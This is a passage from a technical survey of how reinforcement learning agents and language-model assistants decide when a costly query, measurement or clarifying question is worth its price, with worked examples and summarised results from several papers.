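Their own method asks a question when the total future benefit exceeds the cost, so it too compares asking now with never asking. It learned many more of these preferences than the oracle did but gained less from them (0.307 per user against 0.369, before costs). Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of the shortfall came from poor timing, because the oracle also had better information. In a separate comparison over ten tasks, an assistant that asked about everything did worse after costs than one that asked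 nothing.

### Queries that do harm later

So far, the agent has known the full query cost when it makes a query, but some queries also lower later rewards. Gao and colleagues study HeartSteps, a phone-based program that encourages people to walk more. Each day it can send a walking suggestion, a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, or both. That commitment is the reward, so the survey is a query. But frequent surveys can annoy users, who then engage less with the program, making later suggestions less effective.

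Gao and colleagues split the net benefit of measuring into two parts. The immediate part comes from making a better-informed choice today and is never negative. The delayed part is the effect of the measurement itself on later rewards, and it can be negative. If there is no fee, an agent that counts only the immediate part never has a reason to skip a measurement.

Suppose a free survey improves today's choice by 0.3 but lowers tomorrow's reward by 0.05, and the damage then shrinks by 10% a day. The total damage is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the survey loses 0.2 overall, even though its 0.3 benefit is at least six times the harm on any single day.

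Gao and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns when to measure, using 42 simulated users based on real HeartSteps participants. They compared it with always measuring and never measuring:

- **No harm from surveys.** Always measuring did best, and the learning algorithm came close.
- **Very slight harm.** The learning algorithm did best, provided that knowing the user's commitment made enough difference to which suggestion to send.
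- **Somewhat greater harm.** Never measuring did best. The learning algorithm started badly because it had to discover the harm, but it later improved faster.

(The paper's discussion swaps the labels of the two levels of harm, so the order above follows its description of the plots.) Even the greater harm had an average effect of only 0.039 standard deviations on the reward. A lasting side effect can therefore outweigh the value of a query even when the effect would be hard to notice on any one day.

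If every query does the same total harm and the agent knows that amount in advance, it can add the harm to the fee c. In the HeartSteps simulation, the harm also depended on how engaged the user already was, so no single fee was exactly right. Gao and colleagues compared their algorithm with an existing one that assumes a fixed fee per measurement, and the existing one generally earned less reward. It did worse partly because it had to sort continuous quantities, such as engagement, into only four levels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed fee mattered.

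## Learning and search algorithms that never query

Unlike the one-step rule, many standard reinforcement learning algorithms don't estimate what a query is worth. An agent running one of them compares the same action with and without the query fee, and the fee always makes the action look worse.

### Optimism, sampling and Q-learning

The earlier example shows how this happens. It has a known arm at 0.7, an unknown arm whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, 1,000 rounds and a fee of 5. The figures for this example, and any below without a cited source, are original calculations.

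An optimistic agent scores each arm by the top of its plausible range and pulls the arm with the highest score. The unknown arm might score 0.95, the 95th percentile of the agent's belief. In an ordinary bandit this explores well, because the agent sees the rewards and lowers the score if they disappoint. Schulze and Evans explain why it fails when the agent must query to see a reward and each query reduces its total reward. The agent plans as if its optimistic scores were the true averages, and an agent that knew the true averages would have no reason to query. Pulling the unknown arm is worth 0.95 without a query and −4.05 with one. The agent therefore pulls it without querying, learns nothing and faces the same comparison in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 500 on average, which is 200 less than it would earn from the known arm.

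Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, replaces the optimistic score with a success rate drawn at random from the agent's belief each round. The agent acts as if that rate were correct, so a query again looks like a pure loss of 5 and the agent never makes one. Its belief therefore never changes, and throughout the run it pulls the unknown arm in the 30% of rounds when the draw exceeds 0.7. It earns 640 on average.

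Both agents do worse here than one that follows the one-step rule. That agent never queries either, but it stays with the known arm and earns 700. The Bayes-optimal policy earns about 717.

Q-learning works differently. The agent keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each state, and it adjusts an entry after every step. If queries are optional, each action has two entries, and in the long run they settle at

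Q(a, no query) = r + γV
Q(a, query) = r − c + γV

where r is the action's average reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the value of the state that comes next. V is the same in both lines because querying doesn't change where the action leads. The second entry is therefore always lower by c, and the agent learns to avoid querying every action. Random exploration causes a few accidental queries early on, but Schulze and Evans note that this isn't enough when some actions need many.

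The Bellman equation avoids this error because it calculates future value from the agent's belief after the query. A Q-learning table lists the states of the environment but not what the agent knows about them, so it gives the same future value whether or not the agent has queried.

### When the fee is attached to a separate action

The same failure occurs when the agent has to take another action before it can see a reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin and can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty.

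An optimistic agent starts with equally high estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer, smaller one and avoids the penalty for pushing the button that reveals the reward. Since it doesn't see the reward, its estimate stays high and it takes the small coin forever. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it first to find that out. Posterior sampling can fail in the same way if the action that reveals the rewards isn't the best action in any world the agent considers possible.

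Parisi and colleagues fix this by separating exploration from estimated value. At each step, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and divides the logarithm of the elapsed time by the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that state to try the action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Asking to see a reward counts as an action, so the agent eventually asks in every state.

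In one set of tests, asking cost 0.2, the large coin was worth 1, and each small coin was worth 0.1. Across all the paper's environments and ways of hiding rewards, its method was the only one to learn the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs. However, the scores measure the learned policy with exploration switched off, so they leave out what asking cost during learning. The exploration rule has no term for this cost, so the agent would ask just as often if asking cost 20.

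*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that divides training into two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen, and in "optimize" episodes it tries to earn as much reward as it can. While optimizing, it assumes the worst about any reward it has never observed, because some rewards may be impossible to observe. The method outperformed the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and roughly matched it on the other five.

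Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first upper limit on how many steps such an agent spends performing noticeably worse than it could. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing an observable reward, so if rewards appear only 5% of the time, it is 20 times as high as when they always appear. In their experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, at a rate they tuned by hand for each problem. They note that deciding when to stop observing is an optimal stopping problem, as it is in the bandits in earlier sections.

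### Paying to see the state

*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which agents receive their rewards at no cost but incur a cost to measure their state. Its algorithm, AMRL-Q, was designed to stop measuring. The agent can measure the next state or rely on its own prediction. Its value table has separate entries for acting with and without a measurement, and the entries with a measurement start slightly higher so that the agent measures at first.

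As the agent learns, the cost of measuring lowers those entries, and the agent shifts to using its own predictions. Bellinger and colleagues present this shift as the purpose of the method. On a chain of 11 states where every action has a predictable result, the agent replaced all its measurements with predictions in fewer than 30 episodes. This is right because a good model of a predictable world makes measurements redundant.

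In an unpredictable world, even an agent with a perfect model can't know which state it has reached without measuring. Yet AMRL-Q converges to never measuring, as Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) point out in *Act-Then-Measure*. They describe an update that changes both the measuring and non-measuring entries after each step, using the same reward and next state but subtracting the measurement cost only from the measuring entry. In the 2020 version, the agent updates only the entry it used, but the drift is much the same because the agent treats a guessed state as if it had measured it. Starting the measuring entries at a higher value delays the drift but doesn't prevent it.

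A small game used by Krale and colleagues shows how this lowers reward. The agent's first move leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and it can't tell them apart without measuring. Going forward earns 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one. The agent can also return to the start and try again.

An agent that never measures earns 0.8 on average. An agent that measures after each attempt, and goes forward only from the good state, always earns 1 before measurement costs. It needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 measurements on average, so its net reward is 1 − 1.25c, where c is the cost of each measurement. This exceeds 0.8 when c is below 0.16. The one-step rule gives the same threshold, because in one case out of five a measurement replaces a certain 0 with another attempt worth 0.8, an average gain of 0.16. At a cost of 0.05, the best policy earns about 0.94.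 AMRL-Q never measured and averaged 0.82, close to the expected 0.8.

### Tree search over beliefs

Including the belief in the state corrects the flaw in Q-learning, but there are usually too many beliefs to solve the problem exactly. Schulze and Evans therefore tried BAMCP, a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm that Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in 2012 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each real action, the agent simulates many possible futures:

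1. It draws a possible world, such as a success rate for each arm, from its belief.
2. It plays through that world from the present moment. At each point already in its search tree, it chooses an action, with or without a query, favoring choices that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
3. Once it leaves the tree, it finishes the simulation with a quick rule, called a rollout, that never queries.
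4. It adds the total reward to the running average for every choice it made along the way.

After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows without limit, but with a realistic number it queries far too little.

Schulze and Evans attribute this to a circular dependency. The rollout rule is a Q-learner trained only on real observations, so it learns only if the agent makes real queries. The agent makes real queries only if simulated queries lead to more reward. Simulated queries lead to more reward only if the rest of the simulation uses their answers, and an untrained rollout ignores them. Even if an arm gives a reward on ten out of ten simulated pulls, the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other arm.

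Suppose there are 15 rounds, each arm has an expected reward of 0.5 under the agent's belief, and a query subtracts 0.5 from the total. If the simulated agent ignores the answer and picks arms at random, its total averages 7.5 without a query and 7.0 with one. A search that looks 15 rounds ahead then assigns the query a value of −0.5, the same as the next-reward rule does. The search also favors choices with good averages, so it runs few simulations of the query and is slow to find uses for the answer.

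Krale and colleagues encountered similar problems with another tree-search planner. Random rollouts made many measurements, and the penalties for these lowered the estimated value of all earlier actions. Banning measurements during rollouts fixed this. A second problem was harder to fix. After the search tried one measurement and incurred its penalty, it lowered its estimate for the preceding moves, even when better continuations remained untried. Krale and colleagues worked around this by setting a minimum value of zero for actions without a measurement, which works only if the environment has no negative rewards.

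Standard tree search gives a bonus to rarely tried branches, but Tuisov describes this bonus as only an approximation to the value of searching them. The bonus depends on how often the search has visited a branch rather than on what it might find there.

### Two changes in BAMCP++

Schulze and Evans modified BAMCP in two ways and called the result BAMCP++. The first change, delayed tree expansion, makes the search collect several rollouts from a new point in the tree before it starts choosing among the actions there. A single rollout gives a very noisy estimate. For an untried arm under the belief used in their bandit test, the total reward over 15 rounds has a standard deviation of about 5.5, while the first query has a one-step net value of only 1.25. With one or two rollouts per choice, bad luck can easily make the search choose the query too rarely.

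The second change, episodic rollouts, removes this circularity by giving each simulation its own copy of the Q-learner, which continues to learn from the queries made in that simulation. If a simulated query shows that an arm is good, the learner is more likely to choose that arm for the rest of the simulation, and the benefit counts toward the query's average. The rollouts take longer to compute, but they include some of the reward that makes a query worth its fee.

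### The two-armed test

Schulze and Evans compared the two algorithms on a bandit whose arms have success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Each query subtracted 0.5 from the agent's total reward, the horizon ranged up to 40 rounds, and each algorithm used 200,000 simulations. The agent's starting belief about each arm averaged 0.5 but favored rates near 0 and 1, so a single result was quite informative.

In results averaged over 100 runs, for horizons above 15, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return from always pulling the better arm, minus the cost of three queries. BAMCP performed closer to random choice. The agents' query rates explain the gap. With 30 or 50 rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent always queries in the first few rounds. BAMCP almost never queried with 30 rounds and had a low probability of querying with 50.

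The one-step rule does better than BAMCP here. One success raises an arm's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. One failure lowers it to 0.25, and the agent then switches to the other arm, which is still at 0.5. Both results are equally likely, so the expected reward per round rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Both arms start with the same estimate, so testing one forgoes no reward. The agent therefore queries if 0.125 × (n − 1) exceeds 0.5, which is true for any horizon n above 5.

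After that first query, another single result can at most create a tie, so an agent using the one-step rule stops querying. On the actual arms, one query identifies the better arm 80% of the time, and the average reward afterward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table shows expected totals after fees.

| Rounds | Random choice | One-step rule | Better arm, minus three queries |
|---|---|---|---|
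| 12 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 26.5 | 30.5 |

With 30 rounds, an agent that almost never queries can expect about 15 units, compared with 19.7 for the one-step rule. BAMCP searches much further ahead, but the extra depth matters less here than the one-step rule's assumption that the agent will use the answer.

BAMCP++ also had trouble at short horizons. With 12 rounds, it did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, which queries. With 15 rounds, the search's estimated value was still higher for not querying than for querying after 100,000 simulations, even though the one-step formula gives the query a net gain of 14 × 0.125 − 0.5 = 1.25.

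Schulze and Evans explain that most simulations that begin with a query turn out badly because querying is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterward, but this overstates how precise later play has to be. With 15 rounds, the agent makes up for the query's penalty if it uses the answer in 29% of the later rounds and chooses at random in the rest, as long as it makes no further queries. But the search also tries needless queries, each of which lowers the return by 0.5, and three of those are enough to cancel the gain from flawless play.

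The weakness also appears in problems without rewards the agent has to query. Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on a problem with two loops, where the agent must go all the way around one loop to learn whether it is better. BAMCP had done very well in earlier work with four-step loops, but as the loops got longer, its performance quickly fell until it was no better than a simple Q-learner. Exploring the uncertain loop is worthwhile because the agent can repeat it many times if it is good, but BAMCP's simulations rarely included that repetition.

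### Random problems and forks

On larger problems, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners with added query rules. One used the mind-changing cost heuristic, with a tuned constant in place of the estimated number of queries. The other used First-N, which queries each action in each state the first N times the agent tries it. They tested on 25 random problems with five states and three actions, and on the Late Fork and Early Fork problems. Each query cost 0.5.

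The table gives average total rewards, net of fees. The length of a fork is the number of steps in an episode, and the highest possible total in the fork problems equals the number of episodes.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | **60.2** | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | **28.2** | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, length 5, 30 episodes | **27.4** | 25.7 | 25.6 |
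| Late Fork, length 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | **46.3** |
| Late Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | **45.2** |
| Early Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | **25.9** | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 30 episodes | **23.8** | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, length 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | **43.2** |
| Early Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | **42.9** |

On the random problems, BAMCP++ earned more without making more queries, which suggests that it chose its queries better. In a separate test on a three-state Late Fork, it queried at the fork and did not query the unavoidable actions, as the Bayes-optimal agent does.

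First-N scored highest on all four fork problems with 50 episodes. It also queries unavoidable states, but the fees it wastes on them stay the same as the horizon grows, while the agent has more episodes in which to use what it learned. BAMCP++'s search becomes harder with a longer horizon. The largest Early Fork problem spans 250 steps, and BAMCP++ had the same 200,000 simulations per decision as on the smallest. It scored 66% of the maximum on the largest problem, compared with 86% for First-N.

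Schulze and Evans caution that their problems suited First-N. All rewards were 1 or 0, which limits how noisy they can be, and the best actions were rarely close in value, so a single N tuned on the random problems worked on all the problems. If some rewards had a variance of 1 and others a variance of 1,000, no single N would suit both.

### Act-Then-Measure

Krale and colleagues' Act-Then-Measure heuristic avoids a long search by first choosing an action and then deciding whether to measure. It chooses the action as if the state will always be visible from the next step on. The agent scores each action in every state it might currently be in and averages the scores using its current probabilities. This is much easier to calculate than a plan that tracks future uncertainty.

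The agent then decides whether to measure the state it is about to reach, and here it does account for uncertainty. The measuring value is

γ Σ b′(s) [maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, ā)] − c

where b′(s) is the probability that the next state is s, Q(s, a) is the value of action a in that state, and ā is the action the agent would choose without measuring. The bracket is what the agent would lose by taking ā when another action was better.

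For example, suppose one action is right in the next state with probability 0.8 and a different one is right with probability 0.2. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Without measuring, the agent takes the likelier action and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures, it earns 1 − c. The measuring value is therefore 0.2 − c, so the agent should measure if c is below 0.2. This is the value of information from the first section, except that Q also includes a later decision about whether to measure again.

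The heuristic also loses at most the total cost of measuring at every step, Σ γᵗc. If measurements were free, the best policy would be to measure at every step and act on the result. An agent that followed this policy when each measurement costs c would lose at most that total. The heuristic does at least as well, because the measuring value is the best way to decide when to measure, given how the heuristic chooses actions.

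The guarantee is weak when episodes are long. In the grid-world tests by Krale and colleagues, each measurement reduced the reward by 0.05, the discount factor was 0.95, and reaching the goal earned 1. Over an infinite horizon, the guarantee's limit is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which equals the entire reward for reaching the goal.

An example shows that the loss can reach the limit. Suppose one action leads somewhere the agent always knows its state. A second action leads to either of two states that give very slightly more reward, but only if the agent knows which one it is in. The heuristic selects the second action because it assumes that this knowledge will be free. The agent then has to measure at every step, and it loses far more reward by measuring than it gains from the second action.

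Because of the same assumption, the method would need changes to solve active reinforcement learning. With a known arm at 0.7 and an untried arm at 0.5, an agent that assumes all uncertainty will vanish anyway assigns no value to testing the untried arm. It pulls the known arm and then decides whether to query that arm's reward, though querying it would teach the agent nothing. In the problems Krale and colleagues study, uncertainty comes mainly from unpredictable movement, so the agent can often learn something useful without changing its action.

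The learning algorithm based on the heuristic worked well when movement was moderately unpredictable. On a four-by-four grid where each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, the basic version earned 0.75 net of costs and made 2.65 measurements per episode. AMRL-Q earned 0.41 and a tree-search method earned 0.40, both without measuring. When every move was predictable, all the methods earned 1.00 without measuring. When movement was much more random, none earned more than 0.04. These results are averages over only five repetitions.

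### Searching only where observations matter

Recent planning algorithms use the value of information to save computing time. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) studies problems in which the state is partly hidden (partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs) but observations are free. Every possible observation adds a branch to the search tree, so planning for all of them leaves little time to look far ahead.

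The VOIMCP algorithm duplicates each action, much as active reinforcement learning does. One copy uses the next observation and the other ignores it. The agent ignores the observation if doing so loses no more than a fraction κ of the value of using it. κ works like a query fee, but it represents the computing time needed to plan for different observations. The comparison isn't limited to one step, because it also allows the agent to use or ignore each later observation.

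Laouar and colleagues prove that over d steps the loss from ignoring observations is at most

κ × R/(1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward in one step. Small tolerances can add up. With κ = 1%, γ = 0.95, R = 1 and a long horizon, the worst-case loss is 4 units, or 20% of the highest possible return. If κ shrinks suitably during the search, the estimate converges to the true optimal value.

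They tested VOIMCP on tracking a moving target, collecting rocks and a game of laser tag with about 1.5 million possible observations. With 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, it earned more reward on average than all three rivals on every problem, and it searched deeper than the rivals that used observations. The rival that added a bonus for uncertain observations did worst on all three problems. Reducing uncertainty is a poor substitute for the value of information when much of the uncertainty is unrelated to the reward.

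VOIMCP could still fail in the same way as BAMCP. Laouar and colleagues warn that if an observation is very valuable but the search captures that value poorly, the agent may keep choosing to ignore it. They expect the method to work best where the main obstacle is the number of possible histories.

### Giving credit to the query

A learner also has to connect a query with a reward that may come much later. One approach is to pay the agent during training for reducing uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) proposes the training reward

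outcome − c × questions + λ × reduction in entropy

where entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition and λ sets the size of the credit. The paper notes that a small λ may leave the agent asking too little, while a large one may reward too many questions.

Sometimes no λ produces the right queries. In the earlier two-step route example, each step's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so one query removes one bit of entropy. An agent that adds the credit to the one-step rule makes the first query only if λ exceeds 5.6, the fee of 5 plus the reward given up on the test run. But if the first step's reward is 0, the agent is already on the route and λ only has to exceed the fee for a second query. The agent therefore makes that query too, although the answer can't change its choice.

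Another method, IGPO, credits each turn of an agent's work with the change in the logarithm of its estimated chance of success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, identifies IGPO's main limitation as its need for a reliable estimate at every turn. IGPO can also penalize useful questions. Suppose an answer is equally likely to move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2. The credits are +0.47 and −0.92, so the question's average credit is negative, even if the unfavorable answer would save the agent from a serious mistake later. *ICA* (2026) instead traces credit through the information an agent has gathered, back to the web searches and page fetches that produced it.

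Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, base the credit for an observation directly on the value of information. In their example, a robot replacing a control board in an unfamiliar appliance must look at how the cables are connected before it unplugs them, although it won't need that information until hundreds of steps later. To calculate the credit for looking, their method would take recorded episodes in which the robot looked, hide that observation from the history, and estimate how much worse the later decision would be.

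The calculation can keep other observations in the history, so two observations that are useful only together both receive credit. If an exploring agent always queries both steps of the two-step route, hiding the first answer lowers the expected value of the next choice of route by 0.1. The first query therefore gets a credit of 0.1, the same as under omniscient VOI, even though its one-step value is zero.

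Adding both credits to the reward would count the joint gain twice. Strauss and colleagues instead use the credit to set a lower bound. They prove that the expected return without the observation, plus the discounted credit, never exceeds the true value of the action that obtained the observation. A Q-learner can therefore raise any estimate that falls below this sum, so the value of a query can reach the table without passing back through hundreds of intermediate steps.

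The proof assumes exact quantities, and Strauss and colleagues have not yet implemented the estimator or the minimum. In practice, an agent would have to estimate both from recorded episodes, and the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. The agent might then query too much instead of too little.

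## Language-model agents that decide whether to ask

An assistant that asks what its user wants is gathering information about its reward, because the user's wishes determine how good each action is. Asking takes the user's time and attention. Unlike a query in active reinforcement learning, a clarifying question comes before the action. A user's correction is closer to such a query, since the assistant acts first and then learns how well it did.

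### Pricing a question against an immediate reply

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, a method that compares asking with acting before every reply. It needs no training and works as follows in their question-answering tests:

1. A language model lists five possible meanings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores serve as the agent's belief.
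2. The model drafts a reply and estimates how well it would serve each meaning.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under every meaning, updates the belief and estimates the reward of the reply it would then give.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more, after costs, than replying now.

The two values are

V(act) = R(b) + E[R(b′) − cost of the correction]
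V(ask) = E[V(act) after the answer] − cost of the question and answer

Here R(b) is the expected reward of replying under belief b minus the cost of the reply, and b′ is the belief after a correction. The second term of V(act) applies only when the user rejects the reply and corrects it.

V(ask) assumes that the agent acts immediately after receiving the answer, so the rule is one-step. The agent repeats the calculation each turn and may ask again, but the value it calculates for the first question doesn't include the value of any later questions.

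One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. Suppose the agent thinks the 1947 film is 60% likely and the 1994 remake 40% likely, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1. (The figures in this example and the later ones are original calculations.) Replying now earns 0.6 on average and asking first earns 0.9, so the agent should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong reply, and a correction also reduces the reward by 0.1, replying now earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Replying is then better because the user has to make a correction only 40% of the time.

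In the question-answering tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages by word count. Messages within a budget, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the reward for a perfect answer, at twice the budget.

### Results on ambiguous questions and household tasks

The question-answering tests used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and no corrections allowed, answering directly scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 when it asked 1.9 questions on average and 0.553 when it asked 5.6. A version that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not this improved the answer, never scored above 0.540, even with nine questions.

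On this model, REVOIR had only a small advantage over ReAct, a simpler agent that reasons in words and has no explicit penalty for asking. ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. With two larger models, REVOIR gave better answers than every ReAct variant.

When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR replaced some of its questions with corrections. At the largest word budget, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. For the other methods, the combined number of questions and corrections was higher than the number of questions they had asked when the user could not make corrections.

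An agent can sometimes avoid both asking and guessing by answering every version of the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the answer for each version of a film or event, and with more than minimal reasoning its direct answers beat all the interactive methods. The grader did not penalize length, so the longer answers did not lower its score.

The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as nondairy milk or drinks served first. The reward is the share of preferences the agent satisfies, and each question carries a penalty of 0.0005. The table shows results for users whose preferences the agent had not seen in training or in examples.

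| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The one-step rule suits this task because the reward adds up over separate preferences. Suppose a user has ten preferences, and the agent would satisfy one of them by luck half the time. Learning that preference raises the expected reward by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is 100 times the penalty for asking a question. The answer has this value whether or not the agent asks anything else. The best version of REVOIR also tracks a separate probability for each preference, which raised the score without examples from 33.0% to 49.5%.

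Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the one-step estimate "tractable but myopic" but did not compare it with an estimate that plans several questions. They also made REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking, because mixing questions with physical actions makes one-step reasoning difficult, whereas the other methods could ask while cooking.

REVOIR may still have stopped too early. The agent that knew the preferences satisfied 9.5 percentage points more of them than REVOIR did, a difference equal to the penalty for asking 190 questions. But that agent also used a different planning procedure, so better questions might not have gained REVOIR all 9.5 points.

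### Two questions that help only together

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Friday's client meeting." A refundable ticket costs $400 and a nonrefundable one costs $300. The assistant asks, "Has the client confirmed the meeting?" and the user says yes. It then asks, "Has your manager approved the trip?" The user says yes, and the assistant books the nonrefundable ticket.

Before asking, the assistant thought each answer was 70% likely to be yes, independently of the other, and that the trip would go ahead only if both were yes. Compared with the refundable ticket, the nonrefundable one saves $100 if the trip goes ahead and loses $300 if it doesn't. With no answers, the nonrefundable ticket loses $104 on average. After one yes, it still loses 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 100 = $20 on average, so the refundable ticket remains the better choice, as it does after a no to either question. Only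 two yeses make the nonrefundable ticket better, so neither question can change the booking on its own.

If each question takes $5 of the user's time, the rules value them as follows:

| Rule | First question | Second question, after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-reward rule | −$5 | −$5 |
| One-step rule | −$5 | +$65 |
| Best plan | +$40.50 | +$65 |

The two errors can't be told apart until the first yes. As with the two-step route, an assistant using the one-step rule never reaches that point. Even with no penalty for asking, REVOIR would book the refundable ticket immediately, because it asks only when asking is strictly better than acting.

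Unlike a bandit agent, a language-model assistant can work around this problem by combining its two questions into one, "Are the meeting and the trip both confirmed?" If the combined question also costs $5, its one-step value is 0.49 × 100 − 5 = $44. REVOIR could find this value if the combined question were among its five drafts. Combining questions is less useful when the second question depends on the first answer, or when a long list of questions would annoy the user.

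### Buying advice from a language model

Language models can also provide the information. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies an agent that sees its rewards for free but can pay a language model to suggest its next action.

Before each call, the agent's controller predicts the possible replies and what the agent would do after each one. This includes cases where the reply is unreadable or the agent rejects the advice. The controller averages the value of these outcomes and subtracts the value of acting without advice. It makes the call if

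estimated value − β ≥ c

and some of its budget remains. Here c is the price of the call and β is a margin for error. A separate test decides whether to follow the advice: the suggested action's lowest plausible value must be close to the highest plausible value of any action. The agent can therefore pay for advice and then ignore it.

The guarantee for buying advice assumes that every estimate is within β of the true value. The controller then never buys advice worth less than its price, and it wrongly declines advice only when the true value exceeds the price by less than 2β. Until the budget runs out, it therefore loses at most 2β per decision compared with a one-step gate that knows the true value of the advice.

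Shihab and colleagues warn that even this perfect gate "can be arbitrarily suboptimal when an early call changes later learning". The gate can also use up a call that would be more valuable later. The controller counts rewards only until the current episode ends, under a plan fixed before the call.

For example, suppose a call carries a penalty of 1 and improves a decision that comes up once per episode by 0.064 on average. As with the airplane seat preference, no single use outweighs the penalty, so a perfect one-step gate blocks the call. Over 1,000 episodes, blocking it forgoes a net gain of 63, and the loss grows without limit as the number of episodes increases.

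Shihab and colleagues tested the controller on two BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows simple instructions in a grid world. The advisors were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each run had 60 episodes, and the table shows averages over 20 runs with the smaller advisor.

| Method | GoToObj return | Calls | GoToLocal return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
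| Always call | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Call when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Controller | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

The controller helped on GoToObj, and the result was nearly the same with the larger advisor. On GoToLocal, the controller had no measurable benefit but kept requesting advice.

These results depended on a margin of around 0.002, which does not satisfy the theorem. It covered the true error in only about half of the cases where advice appeared useful. The margin that satisfies the theorem was about 2.14, which was too large for any call to pass the test, so the agent never asked for advice when using it.

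Shihab and colleagues also compared the controller with a schedule that made the same number of calls early in each episode, and found no significant difference in any test. The controller seems to have requested a sensible amount of advice, but there is no evidence that its one-step values led to better-timed requests than a simple schedule.

### Training on later turns

The usual training process for chat models follows a next-reward rule, in which people or reward models rate the next reply on its own. A clarifying question doesn't answer the request, so it tends to score below a confident guess.

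In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) score a question after the user has answered it and the model has replied. They simulate several users who mean different things by the same request and prefer the response that gives the most users the answer they expected, which makes the training signal a one-step rule.

They trained three models and tested them on 1,960 questions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how closely the models' answers match what the users expected.

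| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Ask, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ask, then trained on next-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ask, then trained on the reply after the user's answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The models in the last three rows always asked exactly one question, so their gain of 4 to 6 points over next-reply ratings comes from asking better questions. Learning when to ask raised scores less. A Llama 2 model that decided for itself whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked at random at the same rate.

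Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores further questions after the first answer. They also break ties in favor of answering directly. In the flight example, asking one question and then booking gives the same result as booking immediately, so their training would favor booking immediately.

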